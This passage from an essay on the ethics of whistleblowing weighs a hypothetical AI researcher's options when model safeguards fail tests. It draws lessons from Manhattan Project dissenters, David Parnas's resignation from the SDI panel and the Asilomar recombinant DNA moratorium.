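Consider again the researcher whose company is about to release a model that helps with attacks on electricity networks. Suppose the release is nine days away and the safeguards failed in 40 of her 100 tests. She thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone will use the model within a year for an attack that kills about fifty people. The head of security puts the chance at 1 in 2,000, because an attacker would also need access to the network's control systems. The release would cause one death on average by her estimate (50 × 1/50) and one-fortieth of a death by his. Both estimates are partly guesswork, and the release is legal.

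De George's conditions handle this badly. The first requires that the product *will* do serious harm, and the fourth that the danger is likely. A 1-in-50 chance is neither. Her records would convince an impartial observer that the safeguards fail, but not that an attack is coming. So she has no duty even if her own estimate is exactly right, and the same would be true of almost any rare disaster. (IEEE's code, by contrast, covers factors that merely *might* endanger the public.)

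The other accounts depend heavily on what the company tells people.

| Account | The company says nothing about the safeguards | The company announces that the safeguards work |
|---|---|---|
| De George | She may go outside after trying internal routes, if a serious risk counts as harm. No duty | Much the same, since an attack is no more likely than before |
| Davis | A duty only if the release is seriously wrong, which is the point in dispute | A duty, if her work helps to support a claim she knows is false |
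| Bok | She may report her results after trying internal routes, and should not accuse anyone of bad faith | She may accuse the company of a specific false statement |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | A duty to use whatever accountability channels the company has. Going further is praiseworthy | The same duty, with more force, because the claim misleads the people the company should answer to |

Davis's account handles uncertainty poorly because he requires a researcher's beliefs about the wrongdoing to be true as well as justified. If a release is wrong only because the risk is too high, she cannot know whether she has a duty to disclose until someone settles whether the risk is too high. She would do better to act on what she has good reason to believe.

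A more workable standard would make the evidence she needs depend on what she plans to do with it. She can show that the safeguards often fail and that informed people inside the company disagree by a factor of forty about what this means. That seems more than enough to justify asking an independent expert to look, and it may well make asking a duty, because little is lost by asking and the possible harm from failed safeguards is large. It isn't enough to justify telling a newspaper that a blackout is coming. If an evaluator would need five days to repeat her tests, she has four days to persuade the executives or reach the board.

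### Objections to going outside

She promised to keep the company's information confidential, but people who rely on electricity were not parties to that promise, and she had no right to sign away a warning they might need. Delmas (2014) presumes that leaking government secrets is wrong and then considers what could justify it, which is a sensible approach to company secrets too. She should break the promise only as far as the danger requires. She may have to disclose the failure rate of the safeguards, but not the company's training methods or business plans.

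A researcher can also feel loyalty without having promised anything. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, the philosopher Ronald Duska argued that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. He may be right about companies, but his argument is less convincing when applied to the people in them, who did nothing wrong and may lose bonuses or jobs because of what she says. She owes them fairness and probably some notice, but not silence about a risk to strangers.

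She could also be mistaken, and the risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who know about the problem. Suppose fifty staff have seen the results, the danger is in fact negligible, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must know. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes public is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Colleagues don't judge independently, so the real figure would be lower, but the most alarmed person can still go public when everyone else thinks it's a mistake.

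A researcher's best protection against raising a false alarm is to talk first to colleagues who have seen the same evidence and disagree, and then to go to someone, such as an evaluator, who can check the claim in private. If she is wrong, the evaluator has lost a few days' work. A false alarm in the press could unfairly damage the company and make people slower to believe the next warning.

Staying silent can also be a mistake, but people tend not to judge it by the same standard as a false alarm. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly told his boss he hoped that the flight would be safe but that the seals would come back burned almost all the way through, so that someone with authority would stop further flights. He knew his managers would accept that sort of evidence. If NASA had postponed the launch, nobody would have known whether the engineers were right,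 and NASA might have remembered them for an expensive false alarm.

Leaving out details that would help an attacker can make a warning harder to believe. *A justification of whistleblowing* requires disclosures to be informative, truthful and backed by evidence, but the most convincing evidence that an AI model's safeguard fails is a set of instructions for defeating it. A researcher can avoid most of this conflict by giving different people different amounts of detail. An evaluator needs the full instructions to repeat the tests, but a legislator or newspaper reader needs to know only how often the safeguards failed, on what kind of task, and who disputes the result.

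Executives may argue that if a researcher's warning delays the release, a less careful company will release first and the public will be worse off. They could be right, and she should take the argument seriously. But the company has an interest in believing it, and almost any developer could say the same about almost any release. These are good reasons to let an outsider weigh the argument instead of keeping the problem secret.

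People who take a concern outside their company can suffer severely for it. After Boisjoly testified, Thiokol removed him from the accident investigation and gave him a title in the redesign effort but little real work. He later learned that a company president, who had reproached him for making the company's problems public, had ordered staff to keep him isolated from NASA. In July 1986, Boisjoly asked for extended sick leave. McDonald lost a job in which he had managed many people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, though Thiokol denied punishing either man. Retaliation of some kind is common enough that anyone thinking of going outside the company should expect it.

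We should expect more of a researcher with savings and other job offers than of one whose visa depends on her employer, because the duty to prevent harm depends partly on what a person would lose by acting. But personal risk rarely excuses doing nothing, because some warnings are much less risky than others. Silence can harm the researcher too. Thirty years after the Challenger explosion, the engineer Ebeling was still saying that God should not have picked him for the job, according to WFDD's *30 Years After Explosion, Challenger Engineer Still Blames Himself* (2016). His colleague Boisjoly had come to believe they had done all they could, because they had warned the people with the power to stop the launch. Yet he approved of a stricter rule for engineers in general, and in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* he quoted a 1967 article that told them to try the normal channels first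 and, when these fail, "whatever avenues we can find".

### Evaluator, regulator or public

An outside evaluator is usually the best place to start if the dispute is technical. It can repeat the tests within days and keep the dangerous details private. However, it depends on the developer for access to the model, may have signed its own confidentiality agreement, and cannot stop a release. The company may also object to staff approaching an evaluator without permission, which became a dispute at OpenAI in 2026.

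Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can sometimes demand documents or order a company to delay a release. It can also protect trade secrets. But its powers come from particular laws, and if a release breaks none of them, it may be able to do little more than ask questions. It may also have no staff who can judge whether 40 failures in 100 tests is alarming. The researcher could reasonably go to both, so that the evaluator can check the result while the regulator decides whether it has any power to act.

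Public disclosure is the form of whistleblowing that raises the most ethical questions, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022). It can put pressure on a company that has ignored everyone else, and it reaches the people at risk, who may be able to protect themselves. An electricity company, for instance, could tighten access to its control systems. But the researcher can't take the information back, and most readers can't check it. Going public makes sense when the possible harm is grave and the evaluator and the regulator have failed to act or can't act before the release.

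Even then, she should say how sure she is and give the head of security's estimate of 1 in 2,000 alongside her own. Some readers will take her less seriously as a result, but they will know that people who saw the same tests disagreed.

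## Weapons scientists who warned their own sponsors, 1945 and 1985

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had no evaluator or regulator to turn to. They worked for the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme of the United States Army, which paid for the research, controlled the weapon and hid its existence from the public. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. By the end of 1944 that reason no longer applied, and a few began to object to the project's new purpose.

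### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then American allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, Rotblat asked to go home.

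Security officers responded with a thick file claiming that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

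Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. But Rotblat warned nobody, and he first explained his reasons publicly forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). Leaving ended his own complicity, which matters most on Michael Davis's theory of whistleblowing, but it did nothing to protect anyone the bomb might harm. It's hard to blame him for keeping the project secret during the war, but he was also ordered to hide his reasons for leaving. That order is harder to defend, because it applied even to colleagues who already knew about the bomb, and his reasons contained no technical secrets.

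Rotblat later asked other scientists who had joined because of Germany why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought even these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. CERN Courier likewise finds that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue.

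### The Franck Report

Dissent was greater at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had finished its main task of proving that a nuclear chain reaction could work and produce plutonium. Its scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the staff on the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity afterwards. Nine days after the briefing, seven scientists under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, completed a report for the government.

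Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, disclaimed any special authority on national policy. But events had put them "in the position of a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and they felt it their duty to speak. They based that duty on what they knew, regardless of who had paid for the work.

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science and the world had too much uranium for one country to control. A larger arsenal would not help much, since an enemy could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

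They thought the only real protection was an international agreement with inspections, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. They opposed a surprise attack even if no agreement was possible, because using the bomb early would then only start an inevitable arms race sooner, before the United States had built up its lead.

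Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, who included Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether a demonstration could replace an attack. They answered, "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). On 21 June the committee confirmed that it favoured using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

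The advisers may have been right that a demonstration on an empty island would not persuade Japan's leaders to surrender. Franck and colleagues wrote mostly about the arms race that would follow the war. They had reached the right officials and lost the argument, but everyone who judged it was inside the project or the government. Nobody could ask the American public, though the report suggested that Americans might oppose using the bomb on Japan if they knew what it could do, since polls showed that they disapproved of using poison gas there even to shorten the war.

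### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, one of the seven members of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the present phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* shows that it gained 59 signatures in Chicago, but that he rewrote it to win wider support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, and many junior chemists and research assistants.

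In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) gave colleagues at other sites a moral argument for signing his petition. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though they could have been killed for it. The atomic scientists had less excuse for staying silent, he argued, because they risked little more than their superiors' displeasure. He added that they bore more responsibility because the public did not know about the project, so only people working on it could form an opinion. He treated the signatories as a sample of the population who would speak for people they were forbidden to inform.

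The Chicago petition had 70 signatures, but Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, counts more than 150 in total and says that Oppenheimer opposed the petition at Los Alamos. Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled that July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, described handing each section chief questions marked "Secret", then collecting and destroying every copy. Only 23 people, 15% of those who voted, favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Mitchell counts more than 80% in favour of a demonstration, but one of the options was a "military demonstration in Japan", which some voters may have understood as an attack.

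The petition never reached Truman or Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it through Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves. Groves disliked Szilard and wanted to keep the petition from the President. He held it until August, when Truman and Stimson were away in Europe, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

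Groves's delay was enough to stop the petition without anyone rejecting it, and Boisjoly's managers were similarly slow before the Challenger launch. Szilard might have done better to send a copy by a route that avoided Groves. It still might not have persuaded Truman, whose advisers had rejected the Franck committee's similar proposal.

Szilard may also have underestimated the personal risk. The National Archives hold two later lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", and often record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. This is a reasonable guess, but the lists do not show what happened to any particular person.

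### Why they did not go to the public

The cover of the Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person was illegal under the Espionage Act. A scientist who told a newspaper faced prison, and wartime censorship made it unlikely that anyone would print the story. The likely effects of a leak also held Franck and his colleagues back. It would have alerted Japan and might have started the arms race they hoped to prevent. They proposed that the United States choose how the world first learned about the bomb, and a leak would have made that impossible. They also had some reason to think that the President was the right person to tell, since he headed their employer and was the public's elected representative.

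This makes their silence in July 1945 easier to justify than silence about a defective car, which customers can stop driving once they are warned. It doesn't justify keeping the warning secret after the war, when the public knew about the bomb.

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the main secret, that an atomic bomb could be built, and the US government soon published a technical history of the project. Scientists could now discuss the arms race in public without disclosing how to build a bomb. They founded groups such as the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Britain, Rotblat helped set up a similar association, which sent an exhibition about atomic energy around the country by train. He moved his own research into medicine and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists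 from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The American groups' main fight was over who should control atomic energy in peacetime. The May–Johnson bill would have let serving officers hold top posts in the new atomic agency, while Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, explains that Rabinowitch applied in January 1946 to have the report declassified as part of the campaign for McMahon's bill. The officer who forwarded the request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. That seems a good reason to publish it, because it would show the public that the scientists' concern was more than regret after the event.

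Even then, they did not leak it. Rabinowitch received a list of eight changes, and the *Bulletin* printed a censored version in May 1946. Some of the cuts concerned thorium, a possible raw material for weapons, but others were purely political. The censors removed the warning that a surprise attack might destroy the chance of an international agreement. They also inked over a sentence so heavily that nobody could read it until Wellerstein examined an original copy in 2014. As best he could make out, the committee had feared that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany". The petition stayed secret until the early 1960s.

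Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946, and a civilian commission took over the atomic program from the Army the following January. The scientists, who campaigned for this alongside others, had far more influence in those months than in the summer of 1945. Their success was limited because the new law kept most information about atomic weapons secret by default, and the international agreement never came.

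### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas had much more freedom to speak. In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles using sensors and weapons in space and on the ground. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge invited Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join an advisory panel on the computing the system would need. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day and was meant to recommend research that would solve the system's computing problems. He attended one meeting, spent two weeks writing down the difficulties, concluded that nobody could solve them, and resigned on 28 June.

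He was not a habitual critic of the military. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, held a secret clearance and had helped write software for a Navy fighter-bomber. Wordyard (2007) contrasts him with the many critics who objected on moral or political grounds.

Parnas (1985) submitted a set of eight essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, with his resignation. He started from the difference between software and most other things engineers build. A small change in the load on a beam produces a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test a few loads and work out the rest. They cannot do this with software, because changing one digit can change everything the program does next. They also cannot test every case, because even a program with only 300 independent yes-or-no settings has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable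 universe.

Programmers get round this by using software for a long time and fixing the mistakes they find. Parnas recalled seeing debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried military computers in Vietnam. Missile defence allowed nothing like that:

- The program would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could choose, and could change on the day.
- It would run on a network of computers, some of which the attack would probably destroy, and nobody could predict which ones.
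- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war.
- The battle might last only half an hour, so there would be no time to find and fix a fault.

He wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not claim to have proved that the system would fail. A country that could not rely on its defenses could not give up its missiles, so even a system that happened to work would not do what Reagan had asked for.

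### Whether doubters should take the money

Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, quoted the resignation letter Parnas had sent two weeks earlier. Parnas wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to reply to Reagan that "we have no technological magic", and that both the President and the public should know it. He also described the programme as a "pot of gold" for people who wanted research money.

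In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of the programme was not real had repeatedly told him it was good for their laboratory. Old friends had written to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He considered this a breach of professional responsibility. According to a Stanford University summary of his position, professionals must take responsibility for their own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure they are solving a real problem rather than pleasing their superiors.

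Commander James Offutt, the official who received Parnas's letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming methods would not be reliable enough, but that the panel's job was to look for better ones. Charles Seitz, a panel member who stayed, told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that he was not convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible. Others thought Parnas had given up too soon. *Statement on SDI*, a 1985 draft in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, suggested that the critics were "engaging in wishful thinking" and wanted computer science to support views they held for other reasons.

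Seitz made the technical case for the system at a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn. He proposed organising it as a hierarchy of fairly independent parts, which engineers could build and test separately. Bowyer, who turned the debate into teaching material, judged in *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002) that this did not answer Parnas. Seitz had explained how to build the system, but Parnas had objected that nobody could test whether it worked. Parnas's argument seems the stronger one, though a system that cannot be trusted today may still be worth researching.

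His argument is an ethical charge only against people who privately agreed with him. Seitz was unsure, and a researcher who is unsure can honestly take money to find out. An adviser who has made up his mind is in a different position, because the government is paying for his judgement and his name on the panel makes the project look plausible to Congress. The panel's task also left little room for someone who thought its problems had no solution, so resigning was probably more honest than staying to recommend research he expected to fail.

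The charge is weaker against researchers whose work had little to do with missiles. Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, described a Cornell engineer who used the programme's money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. He could reasonably say that his results would be useful even if no one ever shot down a missile. Parnas answered that military funding is an inefficient way to pay for good research, but this is a complaint about policy and does not make the engineer dishonest. Ruina also had deep doubts about the programme, but warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* against pressuring colleagues who accepted its money. Eight people in Berkeley's computer science division went further than Parnas. In *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), they refused to take part and urged others to join them.

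### Secrecy, income and effect

Parnas could publish his argument because it contained no secrets. It relied on Reagan's speech, general facts about software and his own experience, and any competent programmer could check it. In 1945, a scientist could not explain the danger without revealing that the bomb existed. Someone giving a warning is closer to Szilard's position if it depends on confidential test results, and closer to Parnas's if it relies on published methods.

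Parnas gave up the $1,000 a day he earned on top of his professor's salary, but he kept his job. He expected to lose all his other military contracts as well, but reported in 1987 that he had not, though by then he no longer wanted them. His CV includes a 1998 research award from an ACM group and a 2001 prize from a German association of computer scientists for peace. Richard Ruquist, who worked for a missile-defence contractor, had no university post to fall back on. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars*, Ruquist (1988) explained that he had resigned in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme publicly, and that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

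Parnas's effect on the programme is hard to judge. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that he told a congressional committee in December 1985 that the country could not trust the software. Nobody ever built the system, according to Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, but Congress had begun cutting its budget before Parnas resigned, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for it. Missile defence continued in smaller forms. Bowyer cites a count of 20 attempted interceptions over about 15 years, of which six succeeded, none against a target that was trying to escape. Some of Reagan's supporters argue that the programme helped to weaken the Soviet Union whether or not it could work. If so, it may have been worth funding for reasons unrelated to software, but Congress still needed to know whether it was paying for a working defence or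 a way to weaken the Soviet Union.

### Atomic scientists and AI researchers

People now often compare AI researchers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) recalls that Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to develop a bomb before Germany did. He writes that the project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the start but felt powerless to limit what they were making. According to Posner, AI researchers are raising similar alarms while racing to build their own technology.

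The race is the most useful part of the comparison. Scientists joined the project because they feared a rival, and nearly all of them stayed after the rival had dropped out. An AI researcher who joined a company because its competitors seemed more careless should perhaps decide in advance what would make her leave. But the comparison is a little generous to the atomic scientists, since according to Rotblat most of his colleagues were untroubled. Those who did object had more power than Posner suggests once they could speak, as the fight over McMahon's bill showed.

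The analogy is weakest in comparing a company to a state. The atomic scientists worked for a government that could imprison them for talking, whereas an AI company usually relies on contracts, lawsuits and dismissal. The AI staff who signed an open letter in 2026 could publish it themselves, unlike the signatories of Szilard's petition.

A company's leaders are also a worse final authority for an appeal than a government's. Szilard addressed his petition to the President, who was entitled to decide for the country, although Groves made sure he never read it. An AI researcher who takes a concern to the top of her company reaches a chief executive and a board whom the public did not elect, so she has less reason than Szilard to treat an internal appeal as enough. She also has more outside options, because a government can investigate a company without investigating itself. That advantage shrinks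 when the government is a major customer, and it could disappear for classified work.

Parnas may be the better model for her. He had one specific technical objection, about what testing can establish, and he could explain it to a newspaper reader. AI safeguards share part of this problem. Attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence, so passing today's tests does not prove that a safeguard will hold. But a developer can hire people to attack a model before release and can fix many faults afterwards, neither of which was possible with a missile shield. She would have to show that the company can't find the faults in her case, or can't fix them in time.

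## Biologists who disclosed the risks of their own research, 1974 to 1976

In 1974 a group of American biologists warned about experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, unlike the atomic scientists and David Parnas, who warned about projects that governments wanted. The biologists asked laboratories worldwide to hold off. They had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, the laboratories complied.

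Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, such as a frog gene and a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA). They can put it into a living bacterium, which copies it every time the cell divides.

Biologists worried because most laboratories used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory gave it a gene from a cancer virus, or one for antibiotic resistance, and the bacterium escaped, nobody could predict how far the gene would spread or what it would do.

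### From a student's plan to federal guidelines

The first warning was private. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class in 1971 that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and contacted Berg. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. He later had his staff's blood tested and found that all had been exposed to the virus, though none was ill.

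Other scientists went ahead with different genes. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got bacteria to copy recombinant plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance. Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until they published it, but Boyer announced it in June at a specialist conference. Most of those present voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the Academy's president that some of the new molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked for a committee to study the problem and published their warning in *Science* (Singer and Söll 1973).

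The academy put Berg in charge of the committee. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others.

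Richard De George's conditions for whistleblowing would not have required this letter, because nobody could show that harm was likely. Sending it still seems right, because the possible harm was very large and the signatories were asking to pause a few kinds of work for months.

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with journalists present. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research go ahead, provided that the precautions matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as airlocks and filtered cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

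On 23 June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on these recommendations. NIH (1976) described the guidelines as stricter than Asilomar's. They set four levels of physical containment. At the lowest, scientists worked in an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, they worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

### Why the halt held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the halt "universally observed". This would have been hard to verify in every laboratory in the world, but there are good reasons to think it is close to the truth.

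Few scientists could do the experiments, and they depended on each other for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut DNA in the right places, and Cohen had isolated the most useful plasmid. Both had signed the letter, so anyone planning a forbidden experiment might well have had to ask a signatory for supplies.

Biologists also talked about work long before it was finished, which is how Pollack learned of Mertz's plan. When Mertz reported in August 1972 that she had made the molecules, someone in the audience asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*. She answered that she had destroyed them in a steriliser. Academic scientists also get little credit for experiments they can't publish, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had done it. NIH later strengthened this check by asking journal editors to have authors describe the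 containment they used.

Scientists also had a financial reason to comply. NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold this support, which was the public's side of the social contract for science. In 1974 the threat was only implied, since no guidelines existed yet, but a scientist who ignored a request from the most respected people in her field could expect some of them to review her next grant application. The guidelines later made the threat explicit.

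Conscience still mattered a good deal, since Berg and Mertz gave up experiments when no rule required it. Mertz lost out as a result. Yi thinks Mertz might otherwise have been the first person to clone a gene. Cohen and Boyer did so instead, using a joining method that she had helped to discover, and they became the legal inventors of the technique.

The guidelines worked less well once scientists were racing to make something valuable. In January 1977 a researcher at UCSF began using a new plasmid to clone the rat gene for insulin, mistakenly believing that NIH had cleared it. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but, according to Yi, kept working with the clones until early March and only later destroyed them. The university uncovered the breach when it investigated a rumour. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at about this time reported that among its young scientists "it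 seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The breach happened in a university laboratory, even though the guidelines applied there and NIH could in principle withdraw funding. The people who first knew about it had a reason to keep it quiet.

### What companies did

The guidelines bound NIH's laboratories and anyone it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for their grants. A company that funded its own research could legally ignore them.

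Every drug company that one magazine contacted claimed to be following the guidelines voluntarily, according to a clipping filed with a letter from Fornell (1977), a patent administrator. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, told Congress that most industries had decided to comply. Neither source explains how anyone verified this.

Evidence that companies complied is somewhat better from 1980 onwards, when NIH created a formal scheme for voluntary compliance and promised to protect trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by Talbot, an NIH official. Companies also asked NIH's permission to grow recombinant bacteria in volumes above ten litres to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon. A company that submits its plans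 to an outside committee gives a more convincing sign of compliance than one that tells a magazine it complies. But Talbot doesn't say how many companies stayed out of the scheme, and a company that registered a committee could still have broken the rules.

The guidelines also changed at least one company's methods. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, partly to make human insulin. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial version, which the guidelines did not cover. This was arguably safer too, although it sounds like evasion. The guidelines were mainly aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and Genentech knew exactly what it was inserting.

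### Why Congress passed no law

In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, and more than 100 witnesses testified. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete ban until someone had assessed the risk. One major bill in each house got through committee, but no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

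Talbot attributes this to disagreement over what the law should contain. The danger was also starting to look smaller. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Some scientists also lobbied against legislation, and Cohen was heavily involved. In 1980 a much milder bill, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed.

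To address the gap, officials considered writing the guidelines into the agreements that let universities patent and license inventions made with federal money. Fredrickson (1978), then the director of NIH, told a Senate subcommittee that most people consulted supported this, though a number called it "at best a make-shift solution". This approach could cover only companies that needed a licence.

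### Whether the scientists kept too much control

Critics have long complained that the scientists defined the danger too narrowly. At the opening of Asilomar, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they left him out. Signer belonged to Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who argued that scientists alone should not decide who would bear the risks. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars regard the meeting as a case of "insular scientific self-regulation".

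The meeting was short and had to decide which experiments could restart, so it was reasonable to leave the ethics of eugenics off the agenda. But that doesn't justify leaving out people who lived near the laboratories, since they had an obvious interest in whether the bacteria could escape.

The organisers were also less candid about money than about the biological risks. In November 1974, while the halt was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, but most participants at Asilomar did not know. One of Cohen's co-authors asked him about it there and later said that Cohen had refused to discuss it. Cohen maintained that he would not profit personally, but the patent would be worth more the sooner the work resumed, and the people debating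 when to resume it should have been told.

The most serious charge is that the scientists regulated themselves to avoid regulation by others. The guidelines probably did reassure some legislators. But committees in both houses approved bills after NIH had issued the guidelines, so the guidelines can't be the only reason no law passed. The Falmouth findings would have weakened the case for a law no matter who had written the rules.

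Some local governments did act, including the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1976 halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied them. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. This suggests that the Asilomar organisers had less to fear from the public than they thought. In 1978 NIH also gave outsiders a role by requiring each institution's safety committee to include at least two of them.

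By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. NIH had relaxed the guidelines repeatedly, and in 1981 it exempted most experiments with the weakened strain, which accounted for about 80% of studies. This history shows that a warning can turn out to be mostly mistaken without doing much damage, if the people who give it are open about their uncertainty and the rules that follow are easy to loosen. Defenders of Asilomar usually cite the safety record, but it doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because it would look the same if there had never been any danger.

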